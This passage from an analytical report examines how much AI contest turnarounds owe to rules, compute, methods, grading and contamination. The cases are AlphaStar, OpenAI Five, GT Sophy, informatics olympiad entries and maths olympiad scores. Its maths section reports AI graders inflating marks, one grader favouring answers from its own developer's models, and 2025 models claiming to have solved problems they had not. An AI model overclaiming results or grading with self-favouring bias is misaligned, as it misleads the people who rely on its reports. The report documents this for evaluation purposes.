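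DeepMind's tests suggest that the camera alone did not cause the loss, because on its internal ratings the camera version was almost as strong as the version that saw the whole map. The version that lost had trained for only seven days, which may have mattered as much as its view. One game is also very little evidence. A system that wins 74% of its games against these opponents will win ten in a row about 5% of the time and lose any single game 26% of the time, so ten wins and a loss could come from a system whose strength never changed.

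The later evaluation, which DeepMind published in *Nature* in October 2019, was much more informative. AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's public online ladder, used a camera view, and could take no more than 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. Even with these tighter limits, it reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races, and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players. However, this version had also trained for longer, so we can't tell from its results how much the limits weakened it. The ranking also doesn't establish that AlphaStar was better than the best professionals, which many people had inferred from the 10–0.

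### Setting the conditions side by side

Checking any reversal starts with a table of the organiser's rules, with a column for each edition and a row for each condition. Useful first rows cover what the system could perceive, how fast it could act, who could help it, whom it faced, and what counted as finishing. Press reports can fill gaps, but they sometimes give a correct figure and apply it to the wrong rule, as happened with the ten-minute penalty in Beijing.

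A third column records whether each change helped the system in the later edition, hurt it, or did neither. If every change hurt a system that still improved, its ability rose by at least as much as the result suggests. If some changes helped and others hurt, counting them is no use, because one large effect can outweigh six small ones. AlphaStar's view of the whole map, for example, was a single row. Each change that favoured the later winner therefore needs at least a rough estimate of its size.

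The best way to measure the effect of the rules is to find a run in which only the rules or only the system changed, such as the old system under the new rules or the new system under the old ones. Princeton's desert vehicle provided one when it drove the 2004 course after the 2005 race, with its software repaired. The 2026 half-marathon may have included another. Xinhua's photographs show an autonomous entrant called "Tiangong Ultra-2025", which suggests 2025 hardware on the 2026 course, although its software may have been new. Xinhua gives no finishing time for it, but that time is worth requesting from the organiser because it would be better evidence of the rules' effect than the winner's time.

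Without such a run, the old result can often be rescored under the new rules. Tiangong Ultra relied on a human pacer in 2025, so the 2026 rules would probably have multiplied its time by 1.2. Its result would then have been 3:12:50, and the improvement to 50:26 would be a factor of 3.8 instead of 3.2. Rescoring can correct for a change in a weighting or cut-off, but not for a change to the camera view in StarCraft, which affects the play itself. Even where rescoring is possible, a team that had known about the new rule might have prepared differently.

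A physical or logical limit can also help, as the old robot's top speed did. It shows the most that the conditions could have contributed to the gain, though not how much they did contribute. When that maximum leaves most of the gain unexplained, the finer details of the rules don't matter.

The next half-marathon is due on 18 April 2027, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *2027 Beijing E-Town Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Opens Global Registration* (2026). If a team enters an unmodified 2026 Lightning, its time will directly measure how much the contest has changed.

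## Separating computing power from better methods

Even when a contest's rules stay the same, a developer can spend far more on the second attempt than on the first. If extra computing power explains a reversal, another gain of that size will probably take another large increase in spending. If a better method explains it, other teams can copy the method and get similar results for less.

Training compute is the amount of computation used to build a system before the contest. Researchers often measure it in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day equals 10^15 calculations per second sustained for one day, or about 10^20 calculations.

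Better methods are harder to measure. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, propose measuring improvement by how much less compute a later method needs to match an earlier result. They found that by 2019, researchers could match AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet challenge, with 1/44 of the training compute. The required compute had halved about every 16 months. This approach requires someone to repeat an old achievement with newer methods, as OpenAI did for Dota 2.

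### OpenAI Five: eight times the training compute

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy the other's base. OpenAI Five learned the game by playing against current and older versions of itself and adjusting its neural network to make rewarded actions more likely. In August 2018 it lost one game to the professional team paiN Gaming and another to a team of Chinese star players. In April 2019 it beat OG, the world champions, 2–0.

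OpenAI attributed the change to an eightfold increase in training compute. The 2019 version had used about 800 petaflop/s-days, which implies about 100 at the time of the losses. Its practice had grown from about 10,000 to 45,000 years of play. Compute probably grew faster than practice because OpenAI had enlarged the network from 44 million to 157 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) three days after the second loss. OpenAI had expected to need new algorithms, but found that an existing one kept producing better results as the company used more machines for longer.

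The 2019 version won 99.9% of its games against the 2018 version, equivalent to an Elo lead of about 1,200 points. That probably overstates the gain, because the game itself had changed. As Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, older versions had to play under rules they had not trained on. (One of the paper's authors is Przemysław Dębiak, who beat OpenAI's model at AtCoder six years later.)

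OpenAI Five's results against human players also rule out luck as the explanation for its improvement. It won one of its five games against professional teams in August 2018, then all twelve of its major games from that October to the following April.

The rule for couriers, the units that deliver items, also changed. In early August 2018, each hero had its own invulnerable courier, so OpenAI Five's heroes didn't have to retreat to heal and could attack almost constantly. Six days before the August losses, OpenAI began training with the normal rule, a single courier per team that opponents can kill. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) argues that this change did not cause the losses. OpenAI Five had already lost two of three games to Team Secret in a private match with the extra couriers, which supports that view.

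The choice of heroes may have mattered more. A third party set the line-ups for the August losses, whereas OG and OpenAI Five took turns choosing heroes. OpenAI's program chose using its estimates of the chance of winning for all 4.9 million possible pairings of line-ups. After OG's first pick in the opening game, the program's estimate of its own chances rose from 53% to 65%. But OpenAI Five could beat professionals without this advantage. In October, it had won two games against Team Lithium with the line-up from the August losses and on the same major version of the game.

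Even after 800 petaflop/s-days of training, the system could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. This limit made its task much easier, but it doesn't explain the reversal, because the pool had been about the same size in August. OpenAI tried to expand the pool to 25 heroes. After several weeks of training, the system played the new ones at about the level of the top 5% of players, still well short of professionals.

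### How OpenAI kept a trained network through rule changes

The game's publisher, Valve, kept releasing new versions, and OpenAI kept giving the network more information and more possible actions. Training from scratch after every change would have taken too long, so the developers modified the trained network in ways that preserved its skill, a process they called surgery.

When they added units to a layer, for example, they gave the new units random incoming connections and set their outgoing connections to zero, so the larger network at first behaved exactly like the old one. Further training moved the zeros to useful values. When the developers gave the network control of a new action, they introduced it in a small share of practice games and slowly raised the share to 100%, so that early mistakes with the action would not disrupt the rest of its strategy.

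The team performed more than twenty of these surgeries in ten months, and switched to the version of the game used against OG only eight days before the match. They could not have kept up with changes to the game without surgery, though it neither added compute nor gave the system a new way to learn.

After the match, the developers trained a new network, Rerun, from scratch with the final code and rules. Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days of compute and won more than 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues put OpenAI Five's total at 770 petaflop/s-days by the time of the OG match, so Rerun reached a higher level with about a fifth of the compute.

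Rerun suggests that OpenAI's first explanation is incomplete. It used only about one and a half times as much compute as the version that lost in 2018, so an eightfold increase was not necessary once the team knew what to build. But the team had learned what to build during the long run, so the fivefold saving reflects hindsight as well as better methods. A direct test of OpenAI's explanation would give the code and network of August 2018 eight times the compute and no other improvement.

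Computing power also saved time. In early training, using eight times as much practice data in each update made learning about 2.5 times as fast. Berner and colleagues estimate that Rerun would have taken at least five months instead of two with the smaller amount. A reversal can look rapid partly because the developer could afford to run many machines at once.

The extra machines would have achieved much less without careful engineering. Using practice data that was only a few minutes out of date slowed learning significantly, and reusing each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning.

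The published totals count only the processors that adjusted the network, which made up about 30% of the cost. Most of the rest went to playing the practice games. The totals also exclude side experiments.

More compute did not remove every weakness. In the public games after the OG match, 29 of the 3,193 teams beat the system, winning a total of 42 of the 7,257 competitive games. OpenAI reported a win rate of 99.4%, which falls to 99.0% without the 3,140 wins in games that people abandoned. But the team that beat the system ten times in a row accounts for almost a quarter of its losses, which suggests that some people had found a repeatable way to win.

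### GT Sophy: a reversal in 111 days

Sony's agent for the PlayStation racing game Gran Turismo, GT Sophy, needed much less time and hardware. On 2 July 2021, four copies of it raced four of the world's best players and lost 86–70 on points. On 21 October they won the rematch 104–52. Both events used the same tracks, cars and human drivers, according to Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion*, which makes this one of the best-controlled reversals on record.

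GT Sophy was already fast enough in July. It won all three solo time trials against other leading players, by 0.2 to 1.8 seconds per lap, and finished first in two of the three team races. The last race, on the Sarthe circuit, counted double, and Sony AI says it exposed critical weaknesses in GT Sophy's tactics among several cars at high speed.

Racing etiquette was another problem, because human stewards penalise drivers for causing collisions and their judgements are hard to turn into a formula. A week before the July event, Sony's team heard that the agent was aggressive enough to risk disqualification and rewrote some of its rewards, according to GTPlanet's *Gran Turismo Sophy AI Development Diary #2* (2022).

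After the loss, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues improved the training regime, enlarged the network, slightly changed the agent's inputs and rewards, and gave it a better mix of practice opponents (*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, 2022).

The choice of training opponents mattered because a person may brake slightly earlier than GT Sophy would. When that happens, an agent that has raced only copies of itself hits the car in front and gets a penalty. The team therefore included older agents and the game's slower built-in drivers among the opponents. In tests of the October system, an agent that trained only against the built-in drivers became too aggressive, and one that trained against aggressive opponents became less competitive.

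The team also staged situations that rarely arise on their own. For example, a car must follow closely behind another on a long straight to overtake by slipstreaming, which might not happen in a given race. A retired professional helped identify these situations, and the agent practised many variations of them.

GT Sophy's new learning algorithm estimates a range of possible future rewards instead of only their average. On one track, the agent would not have beaten the best human lap without this feature. But the July agent already had it, so it helps explain GT Sophy's speed but not the reversal in the team result. The published tests show which parts each version needed, but not how much each change made after July contributed to the reversal.

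Each racing agent trained for 7 to 12 days on 21 PlayStations and one graphics processor, or half of a newer one. OpenAI Five used up to 1,536 graphics processors for adjusting its network alone. In the 111 days between the events, one set of Sony's equipment could have completed 9 to 15 training runs in a row. Sony could also run many sets at once, since GTPlanet describes a cloud service with thousands of consoles. The computing power needed for one run is therefore fairly clear, but the total used to find the winning version is unknown.

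People did much of the choosing among saved versions. A committee narrowed them down using test results, tournaments between agents, and reports from human test drivers. For the start at Sarthe, it chose a version that handled crowded corners well, then had the cars switch to a more competitive one after 2,100 metres.

The starting grid also affected the final score. In October, GT Sophy's cars started first, third, fifth and seventh, based on qualifying times. If no car had overtaken another, the team would have won 88–68, a margin of 20 points. The other 32 points of its actual 52-point margin came from places gained during the races. Luck is unlikely to explain the win, because a friendly rematch immediately afterwards, with the crowd-friendly version driving throughout, had a similar result.

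### The informatics olympiad: what 50 submissions hide

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) gives school students six programming problems over two five-hour sessions, with up to 100 points for each problem. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best result on each subtask, or part of a problem. This rule rewards test-time compute, because a system that writes thousands of programs loses no points if most of them are wrong.

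OpenAI's 2024 entry, o1-ioi, depended on a strategy that people had designed for this contest:

1. It wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. It generated random test inputs and grouped programs that gave identical outputs.
3. It ranked the groups with a learned scoring formula, lowering the rank of those that failed tests.
4. It submitted programs from the best groups, starting with the hardest subtasks.

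The system scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Choosing 50 of its programs at random would have earned an average of 156, according to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection strategy, it would have scored 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

The limit mattered so much because more submissions raise the chance of success even when the model is no better. If one program in a thousand is correct, the chance that at least one of 50 random submissions is correct is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%. With 10,000 submissions, the chance is more than 99.99%, because the contest's judge can be used to find a correct program.

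The 49th-percentile result therefore reflects the model together with its test-time compute, its selection method and the submission limit. The higher score shows that the model could already produce many of the necessary programs, so a better way of choosing among them could have raised its rank substantially. It doesn't mean the 2024 entry deserved a gold medal, since recognising a correct solution is part of the task.

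OpenAI also estimated its systems' Codeforces ratings, which work much like Elo ratings. These help to separate the contributions.

| System | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | |
| o1-ioi, with more training on programming | 1807 | 134 |
| The same, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 285 |
| The same, with the full hand-built strategy | 2214 | 122 |
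| Early o3, without the hand-built strategy | 2724 | 510 |

Choosing among o1-ioi's programs added 407 points, three times as much as the extra training. A simple filter accounted for more than two thirds of that gain. The later model, o3, scored another 510 points higher without the hand-built strategy.

A version of o3 also scored 395.64 on the 2024 olympiad problems, enough for gold within the 50-submission limit. OpenAI ran this test after the event, though the problems were newer than the model's training data. The system wrote about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computing power to produce. During training, o3 had learned to check its own work, often by writing a slow but simple program and comparing that program's answers with a faster one's.

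OpenAI concluded that large-scale training could replace hand-built strategies. The evidence for this is good, but it doesn't separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing power. OpenAI says o3 was trained with significantly more compute than o1, but doesn't say how much more. Although o3 wrote fewer programs, it didn't necessarily use less test-time compute, because it may have reasoned for much longer about each one.

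At the 2025 IOI, OpenAI's entry finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants. The Decoder reported that it combined several general-purpose reasoning models, none of them trained specifically for the contest. The strongest was the model that had just reached gold level at the mathematics olympiad. The entry had the same time and submission limits as the human contestants. OpenAI had risen from the 49th percentile to the 98th in one year while dropping its custom model, so a technique specific to this contest probably doesn't explain the gain. OpenAI did not publish how much compute either year's entry used, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from extra compute.

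### Nvidia's more open accounts

In August 2026, Nvidia's system scored 535.4 out of 600 at the IOI. The top human contestant, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, which Xinhua's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) confirms. Nvidia ran the system unofficially during the contest, without supervision by olympiad officials. The system had no internet access and worked under the same time and submission limits as the human contestants. It used up to 760 graphics processors at once.

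Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, who built Nvidia's system, note in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* that it is hard to isolate what produced other companies' medals because their systems are closed. Nvidia published scores for each stage of its own system's development, measured on the 2025 problems, for which the gold threshold was 438.3.

| Stage | Smaller model | Larger model |
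|---|---|---|
| Before special training, one program per problem | 130 | 273 |
| After training on another model's worked solutions | 280 | 304 |
| After reinforcement learning | 291 | Not used |
| With repeated attempts and 50 submissions | 468 | 502 |

The last stage had five rounds. In each, the system wrote up to 200 programs for a problem, submitted ten that differed from one another, and used the scores to write the next batch. These repeated attempts added 198 points to the larger model's score, while special training added 31. For the smaller model, the two contributed about equally.

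Even with figures this detailed, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between training and extra attempts, because each increases the gain from the other. When the best of 200 programs counted on each subtask, special training raised the smaller model's score from 272 to 461, a gain of 189 points. With one program, the gain was only 161 points.

For the live contest, Nvidia accepted lower-quality attempts so that it could make more of them. It stored the model's numbers less precisely, which lowered the average score of a single program from 59.4% to 52.8% on the 2025 problems but made the model 3.7 times as fast. In the final round, the system wrote 1,000 programs for each problem instead of 200.

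Five later runs of the standard method on the 2026 problems scored between 495.0 and 545.8, with a mean of 521.72. On average the system outscored Xu, the best contestant, but its lowest run would have finished just behind Xu, so it was not certain to win.

A strong model can get ordinary results with a much simpler set-up. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on olympiad tasks with medium reasoning effort, one program per attempt and no feedback. The model scored 28.6 points above the average contestant on one task but below average on two others. The contestants had 50 submissions, so the results reflect the set-up as much as the model.

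### Dividing the credit

| Reversal | Computing power | Engineering | New ideas | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five, 2018–2019 | Eight times the training compute | Surgery, a larger network, better settings | Few, since the learning algorithm already existed | How the 2018 code would have done with the same increase |
| GT Sophy, July–October 2021 | Little per training run | Rewards, practice opponents, network size, choice of version | A new learning algorithm, already in use at the loss | The number of training runs and the credit due to each change |
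| OpenAI at the IOI, 2024–2025 | Probably more in training, unclear while answering | A hand-built strategy in 2024, general models in 2025 | Models that learn to check their own work | Both kinds of compute for both entries |

The boundaries between these columns are partly a matter of judgement. For example, OpenAI's surgery could count as a new idea, and a larger network costs more to train. Spending also includes people's time, which none of these developers reported. A bigger prize or more entrants can increase that time, as in the desert race of 2005.

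Computing power used at test time is especially easy to overlook because a model's name doesn't indicate it. OpenAI did not say how much its 2026 AtCoder entry used, whereas Sakana AI, unusually, published the total cost of its own AtCoder win.

When a developer does not publish its costs, a cheaper system that later matches the result is useful evidence. Nvidia's smaller model uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, but it had passed the 2025 gold threshold by September 2026. Its training depended on worked solutions from a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so its full cost includes part of the cost of building that model.

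## Checking the questions and the grading in the mathematics olympiads

Mathematics olympiads ask for written proofs that someone has to read and judge, whereas programming contests run each entrant's program on a computer, which seldom leaves any doubt about whether it works. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), students get six problems, each worth seven points, over two sessions of four and a half hours each. The best AI result rose from 28 points out of 42 in 2024 to full marks in 2026. The kind of system, the graders and the arrangements for AI entrants all changed between those years, so the scores need checking before anyone compares them.

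### From silver to full marks

Google DeepMind used AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together on the 2024 problems. People translated the problems by hand into a form the systems could use, and the systems then worked for two to three days. They solved four problems and finished one point below the gold-medal cutoff, as Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) note in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*.

In March 2025 the test was the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which also has six proof problems worth seven points each. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave it to eleven publicly available models and had two experts mark every solution. Seven models scored below 5%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 25%, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 released in May got 30%.

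In July 2025, experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six IMO problems within the time limit, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*. Both worked in ordinary language, so nobody had to translate the problems. Each scored 35 points, exactly enough for gold.

Public models then caught up. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a score of 95% on the 2026 USAMO. That July, Huawei reported full marks (42 points) at the IMO, as did Xiaohongshu, known in English as RedNote (Chen, 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Only seven of the 666 students achieved full marks. Nvidia's system scored 30, one point above the gold cutoff. Anthropic reported 42 for Claude Opus 5 in the model's system card, a document about its abilities and safety.

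| Result | Score out of 42 | Could the public use the system? | Who marked the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, IMO 2024 | 28 | No | Software checked the formal proofs |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, USAMO 2025 | 10 | Yes | Two experts per solution |
| Google DeepMind, IMO 2025 | 35 | No | IMO coordinators |
| OpenAI, IMO 2025 | 35 | No | OpenAI arranged its own marking |
| GPT-5.4, USAMO 2026 | 40 | Yes | Three AI models, then human reviewers |
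| Huawei and Xiaohongshu, IMO 2026 | 42 each | Unclear | IMO graders |
| Nvidia, IMO 2026 | 30 | Partly, and fully afterwards | IMO graders |
| Claude Opus 5, IMO 2026 | 42 | Yes, once released | Three AI models, and experts for one solution per problem |

The last two columns cover two of the checks that a result like this needs. The other two are whether the organiser certified the score and whether the questions were newer than the system's training data.

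### Released and unreleased systems

The best AI score rose from about 25% on the USAMO in March 2025 to 83% on the IMO in July, but the March test used public models, while the July score came from systems that were not public. The research group behind the USAMO test, which runs the testing platform MathArena, also tested public models on the 2025 IMO problems, and none reached 40%.

Even that gap exaggerates the two companies' lead. Moshkov and colleagues cite work from the same year by Huang and Yang, who reached gold level on the 2025 problems by having publicly available models repeatedly check and revise their own proofs. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that Google's Deep Think system had already solved a USAMO problem at level 30 on a common difficulty scale. The IMO problems it solved in July were between levels 5 and 25, so the gold medal revealed little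 new about its ability.

Comparing public models with public models gives a fairer picture of the pace. These are the best scores for each developer that appears in both of the group's USAMO tests:

| Developer | USAMO 2025 | USAMO 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3, 22% | GPT-5.5, 98% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 74% |
| DeepSeek | R1 (May version), 30% | V4-Pro, 61% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7, 4% | Claude Opus 4.6, 47% |

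The olympiad comparison is the best evidence of progress in the sequence, because one group ran both tests and people checked the marking in both years. Models from all four developers improved a great deal. An easier exam in 2026 could explain part of the gain, since it would have helped all of them.

### Who marked the proofs

Marking a proof takes an expert's time, so researchers have tried giving the job to AI models. In 2025, Petrov and colleagues gave three models a marking scheme, a correct solution and a marked example, and compared their marks with those of experts. Two of the models awarded points for wrong or unjustified steps and inflated some scores by a factor of up to 22. The third, o4-mini, was closer to the experts but gave about 41% more points to answers from models made by OpenAI, its own developer.

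The mistakes matter more because the 2025 models' answers almost always included a claim to have solved the problem, whereas students usually know whether they have solved one. Two answers from o3 were rare exceptions, in which it wrote that it could not produce a rigorous proof.

| Proofs by | Marked by | Human score out of 42 | AI grader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, USAMO 2025 | o3-mini | 1.2 | 23.8 |
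| Claude Opus 4.6, USAMO 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.7 | 27.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, USAMO 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.7 | 24.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, USAMO 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| Nvidia's system, IMO 2026 | Nvidia's own checking models | 30 | About 32 |

AI graders have improved, but when they make mistakes, they still tend to give too many marks. The MathArena group therefore used a jury of three models for the 2026 USAMO. One model first rewrote every proof in a standard format so that style would not affect the marks. If the jury's three marks were close, the lowest one counted. If they were far apart, each model read the others' assessments and marked again, and the lowest of the new marks counted. People then reviewed every solution. The jury's totals were within one percentage point of the final scores for the three models with published comparisons. The wording of the marking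 scheme mattered more than the reviewers had expected, because small ambiguities often misled the AI graders.

Anthropic's grading panel for Claude Opus 5 included Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had both graded the USAMO too generously. The result is more credible because all three graders had to agree that a proof was correct, and because human experts marked one solution per problem, which Anthropic had chosen in advance. The experts gave all six solutions full marks.

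Other perfect scores are less well supported. The investor Deedy Das tested four models himself and said that each scored 42, according to The Straits Times' *AI scores 100% at top maths contest* (2026). According to Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026), agents based on Claude marked the answers, and much of the press treated these scores as equivalent to the official ones.

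Generous marking matters most when a score is near a medal cutoff. Nvidia's checking models and a separate AI jury that marked the proofs afterwards both gave about two points too many on problems 3 and 6. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that AI graders share a blind spot, in which case adding more graders wouldn't help. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026) reports that AI graders gave a cheap open model 30 points. If those graders were also two points too generous, the model missed the gold cutoff of 29.

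Human graders can also be biased if they know a machine wrote the proof. At the 2025 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, the official graders knew which solutions came from AI. The organisers of Hungary's Miklós Schweitzer contest that year hid this information from the graders, which is the better design.

### What an official score certifies

The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google DeepMind's 35 points in 2025, as Dawn (2025) reported. OpenAI was outside the official arrangement and announced its own score. According to The Sizzle, Dolinar also said that the IMO could not check how the systems worked, how much computing power they used or whether people had helped them. The organiser of the 2025 ICPC programming finals likewise confirmed the answers but not how the systems produced them.

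Some people at the event thought that even the marking was less official than it sounded. In a statement that Willison reproduces, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said that IMO coordinators, the officials who settle students' marks, had "officially graded and certified" the company's results. One coordinator wrote in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* that company representatives had walked around the closing party with laptops, asking for marks on the spot. Students' marks, by contrast, come from confidential marking schemes, talks with team leaders and discussion among coordinators. *IMO 2025* (2025), a participant's account of the event, calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best".

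The critics have a good point about procedure, but the procedure probably didn't change the scores. Both companies' systems produced complete solutions to five problems, and graders have less to negotiate when marking a complete proof than a partial one. The objection would be more serious for a system with many half-finished proofs.

The rules seem to have been stricter in 2026. Xiaohongshu said that companies received the problems only after the students had finished, had to submit within a set time, and could not let anyone help the system. Nvidia took part officially and then published much of what the IMO cannot check. Its system wrote 384 attempts per problem in the first round, and two models gave 16 verdicts on each attempt. The system used about 4,800 hours of processor time but had found the proofs it submitted in less than a third of that. Nvidia also released the models, code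 and proofs, so outsiders can repeat the run, which is better evidence than a certificate.

### MathArena and contaminated questions

MathArena's method for avoiding contamination is to test models on contests as they take place. Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *MathArena*:

1. The researchers copy the problems from the official source and check them for errors.
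2. They run each model four times on every problem, with the settings its developer recommends, and average the results.
3. If the answer is a number or formula, a program compares it with the correct one. An AI model checks the program's verdict, and people look into any disagreement.
4. If the answer is a proof, two people mark it against a scheme written in advance, without knowing which model it came from.
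5. The public ranking carries a warning beside any model that came out after the contest.

The group also used new contests to detect contamination in old ones. Developers often quote their models' scores on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 questions a year with whole-number answers. If a model scored much higher on the 2024 questions than on the 2025 ones, the 2024 exam might have been easier. The researchers used students' results to adjust for this. If the top tenth of students scored five points more in 2024, for example, a model at their level should also have scored about five points more.

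Most models scored 10 to 20 percentage points above the expected score on the 2024 exam, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored nearly 60 points above it. The excess was much smaller on a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students, probably because it is less well known and its questions appear in less training data. The method assumes that a harder exam affects students and models equally. This may not be exactly true, but the error could hardly account for a gap of 60 points.

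A new contest can also contain old questions. The researchers searched online and found problems similar to eight from the 2025 AIME and one from the Harvard-MIT tournament. Most were among the easier ones and did not affect the overall results.

Contamination can create a false reversal if a developer's old model fails a new exam and its next model later passes it. The original DeepSeek-R1 averaged half a point out of seven on the first problem of the 2025 USAMO. The May version got full marks on it in all four attempts. The newer model may have been much better at mathematics, but the problem and its solutions had been online for weeks when the model came out, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain, if any, came from contamination.

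Even the dates can be hard to establish. Petrov and colleagues say that Gemini 2.5 Pro was available before the 2025 USAMO problems became public. *Beyond Benchmarks*, from the same group, says that the best model released before the contest scored just under 5%, which implies that Gemini came later. The starting point for the year's progress is therefore either Gemini's 25% or about 5%. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO but came out a month after it, so the 95% scored by GPT-5.4, released in the month of the contest, is probably the safer figure.

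The AI systems seem less likely to have seen the 2026 IMO problems or their solutions beforehand. Nvidia's system worked on the problems during the contest, without internet access. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on research questions from June 2026 because they were recent enough to avoid its training data, and the IMO problems were newer still, since the contest took place in July.

### The case for contests as the gold standard

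Sculley and colleagues make the fullest argument for relying on contests. They first explain why older tests worked. Researchers drew the training and test examples at random from the same source, so any pattern that helped a model in training was just as common in the test. The test score was then a fair estimate of how the model would do on more data of the same kind. This method held up well. For example, even after researchers had reused ImageNet for years, its ranking of image classifiers stayed much the same on new photographs.

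Sculley and colleagues argue that the method fails for systems such as language models. People want to know how these models handle tasks unlike any in their training data, but developers train them on so much text that it is very hard to establish what it contains. Once someone knows the answer to a riddle, it no longer tests whether they can work it out. Every major language model the team had tried showed detailed knowledge of standard test datasets from Kaggle.

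Sculley and colleagues therefore propose a strict rule: treat a test as leaked as soon as anyone has put it online or sent it over a network to a model. Under this rule, no published, fixed benchmark can be trustworthy for long. Researchers have to choose between a test that others can repeat exactly and one that they can trust, and Sculley and colleagues choose trust. They think others should repeat the procedure with new tasks each time.

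Contests fit this requirement because the entrants work in parallel, so organisers can compare them without using a task twice. Organisers can also run the entries on sealed computers, or ask questions that nobody can answer yet. In one contest, 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that laboratories had not yet worked out, and the organisers scored the predictions months later against new discoveries. Another contest freezes the entries for three months and then tests them on software faults that people reported during that time.

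The argument is strongest for contests of that kind, where the answers do not exist when entries close. The IMO gives less protection because companies receive the problems on their own computers. Under the strict rule, the 2026 problems had already leaked when Anthropic used them. But the rule is stricter than necessary for a model that has finished training and has no internet access, because leaked problems can no longer reach it. MathArena relies on this weaker condition, which makes testing far more practical but requires trusting what developers say about their training data.

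Sculley and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that new benchmarks appear almost daily, so there is no shortage of fresh questions. They reply that each benchmark loses its value once it is published. Another is that a deadline excludes good ideas that take longer to develop. They reply that combining the submissions to a Kaggle contest rarely beats the best single submission by much, so the entrants must have found nearly everything there was to find. The second reply is weaker because it shows only that the entrants had no better ideas by the deadline.

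### How much six problems can show

One olympiad problem is worth 7 of the 42 points, or 17% of the total. Suppose a hypothetical system has a 75% chance of solving each problem and gets nothing for the ones it fails. Its average score would be 31.5, but in any one year it would get one of these:

| Problems solved | Score | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 42 | 18% |
| 5 | 35 | 36% |
| 4 | 28 | 30% |
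| 3 or fewer | 21 or less | 17% |

The same system could match the 2024 silver, the 2025 gold or the 2026 perfect scores. If it entered two years in a row without improving, its score would rise by at least one whole problem 37% of the time.

Because real problems differ in difficulty, a system's score depends partly on whether the organisers happen to choose problems it can solve, and repeated attempts can't remove this kind of luck. A system that always solves the four easiest problems and never the other two will score 28 however often it tries. Claude Opus 5 solved each of the 2026 problems four times out of four, so it is very likely to solve those six again. But a perfect record on six problems is still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with failing more than a third of similar problems in future.

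A better proof for problem 6 would have raised Nvidia's score from 30 to 33. Its system kept searching after the contest and found this proof after almost eight and a half hours. Independent mathematicians unofficially gave it four points, compared with one for the earlier attempt.

Luck alone cannot explain the gains on the USAMO. Even if each problem counts as a single trial, OpenAI's rise from 22% to 98% is more than four times its standard error. Google's and Anthropic's gains are each about twice their standard errors.

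The MathArena group agrees that proof contests can't reliably rank models against each other, though it says they can track the progress of the field. But it reports that three contests with numerical answers, each with at least 30 questions, ranked the models in nearly the same order, with correlations above 97%.

### Missing results, interested sponsors and full marks

A company that enters an olympiad can stay silent if its system does badly. If ten companies entered systems like the hypothetical one above, each with an 18% chance of a perfect score, the chance of at least one perfect score would be 86%. The public might hear only about the perfect scores. Nvidia's report is a partial exception, since it includes two problems on which the system got one point each. A published list of entrants would solve the problem, as public standings already do in some contests. MathArena does something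 similar by testing the models itself and posting weak results beside strong ones.

Another difficulty is that companies pay for contests they also enter. OpenAI sponsored the AtCoder finals in which its systems competed. Google owns Kaggle, where the case for contests as the gold standard originated, and Sculley and colleagues disclose this in their paper. They also argue that organisers want scoring rules that reward real performance because they need the winning solutions to work. That argument is fair when a company wants a better way to make vaccines, but less so when it is advertising a model. *Beyond Benchmarks* recommends that people with no stake in the results run evaluations. The IMO largely meets that standard, since its problems exist to test students.

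Perfect scores raise a different problem, because next year's winner can't score higher. In 2025, Balunović and colleagues warned that contests with numerical answers might reach this point as early as 2026. They were right, as GPT-5.5 gets 97% on both the AIME and the Harvard-MIT tournament.

The MathArena group's answer is to drop exhausted tests and add harder ones. This keeps the scale open at the top but makes it difficult to compare one year with another. To connect the tests, the group estimates an ability θ for each model, along with a difficulty d and a sharpness α for each question. The chance of a correct answer is then

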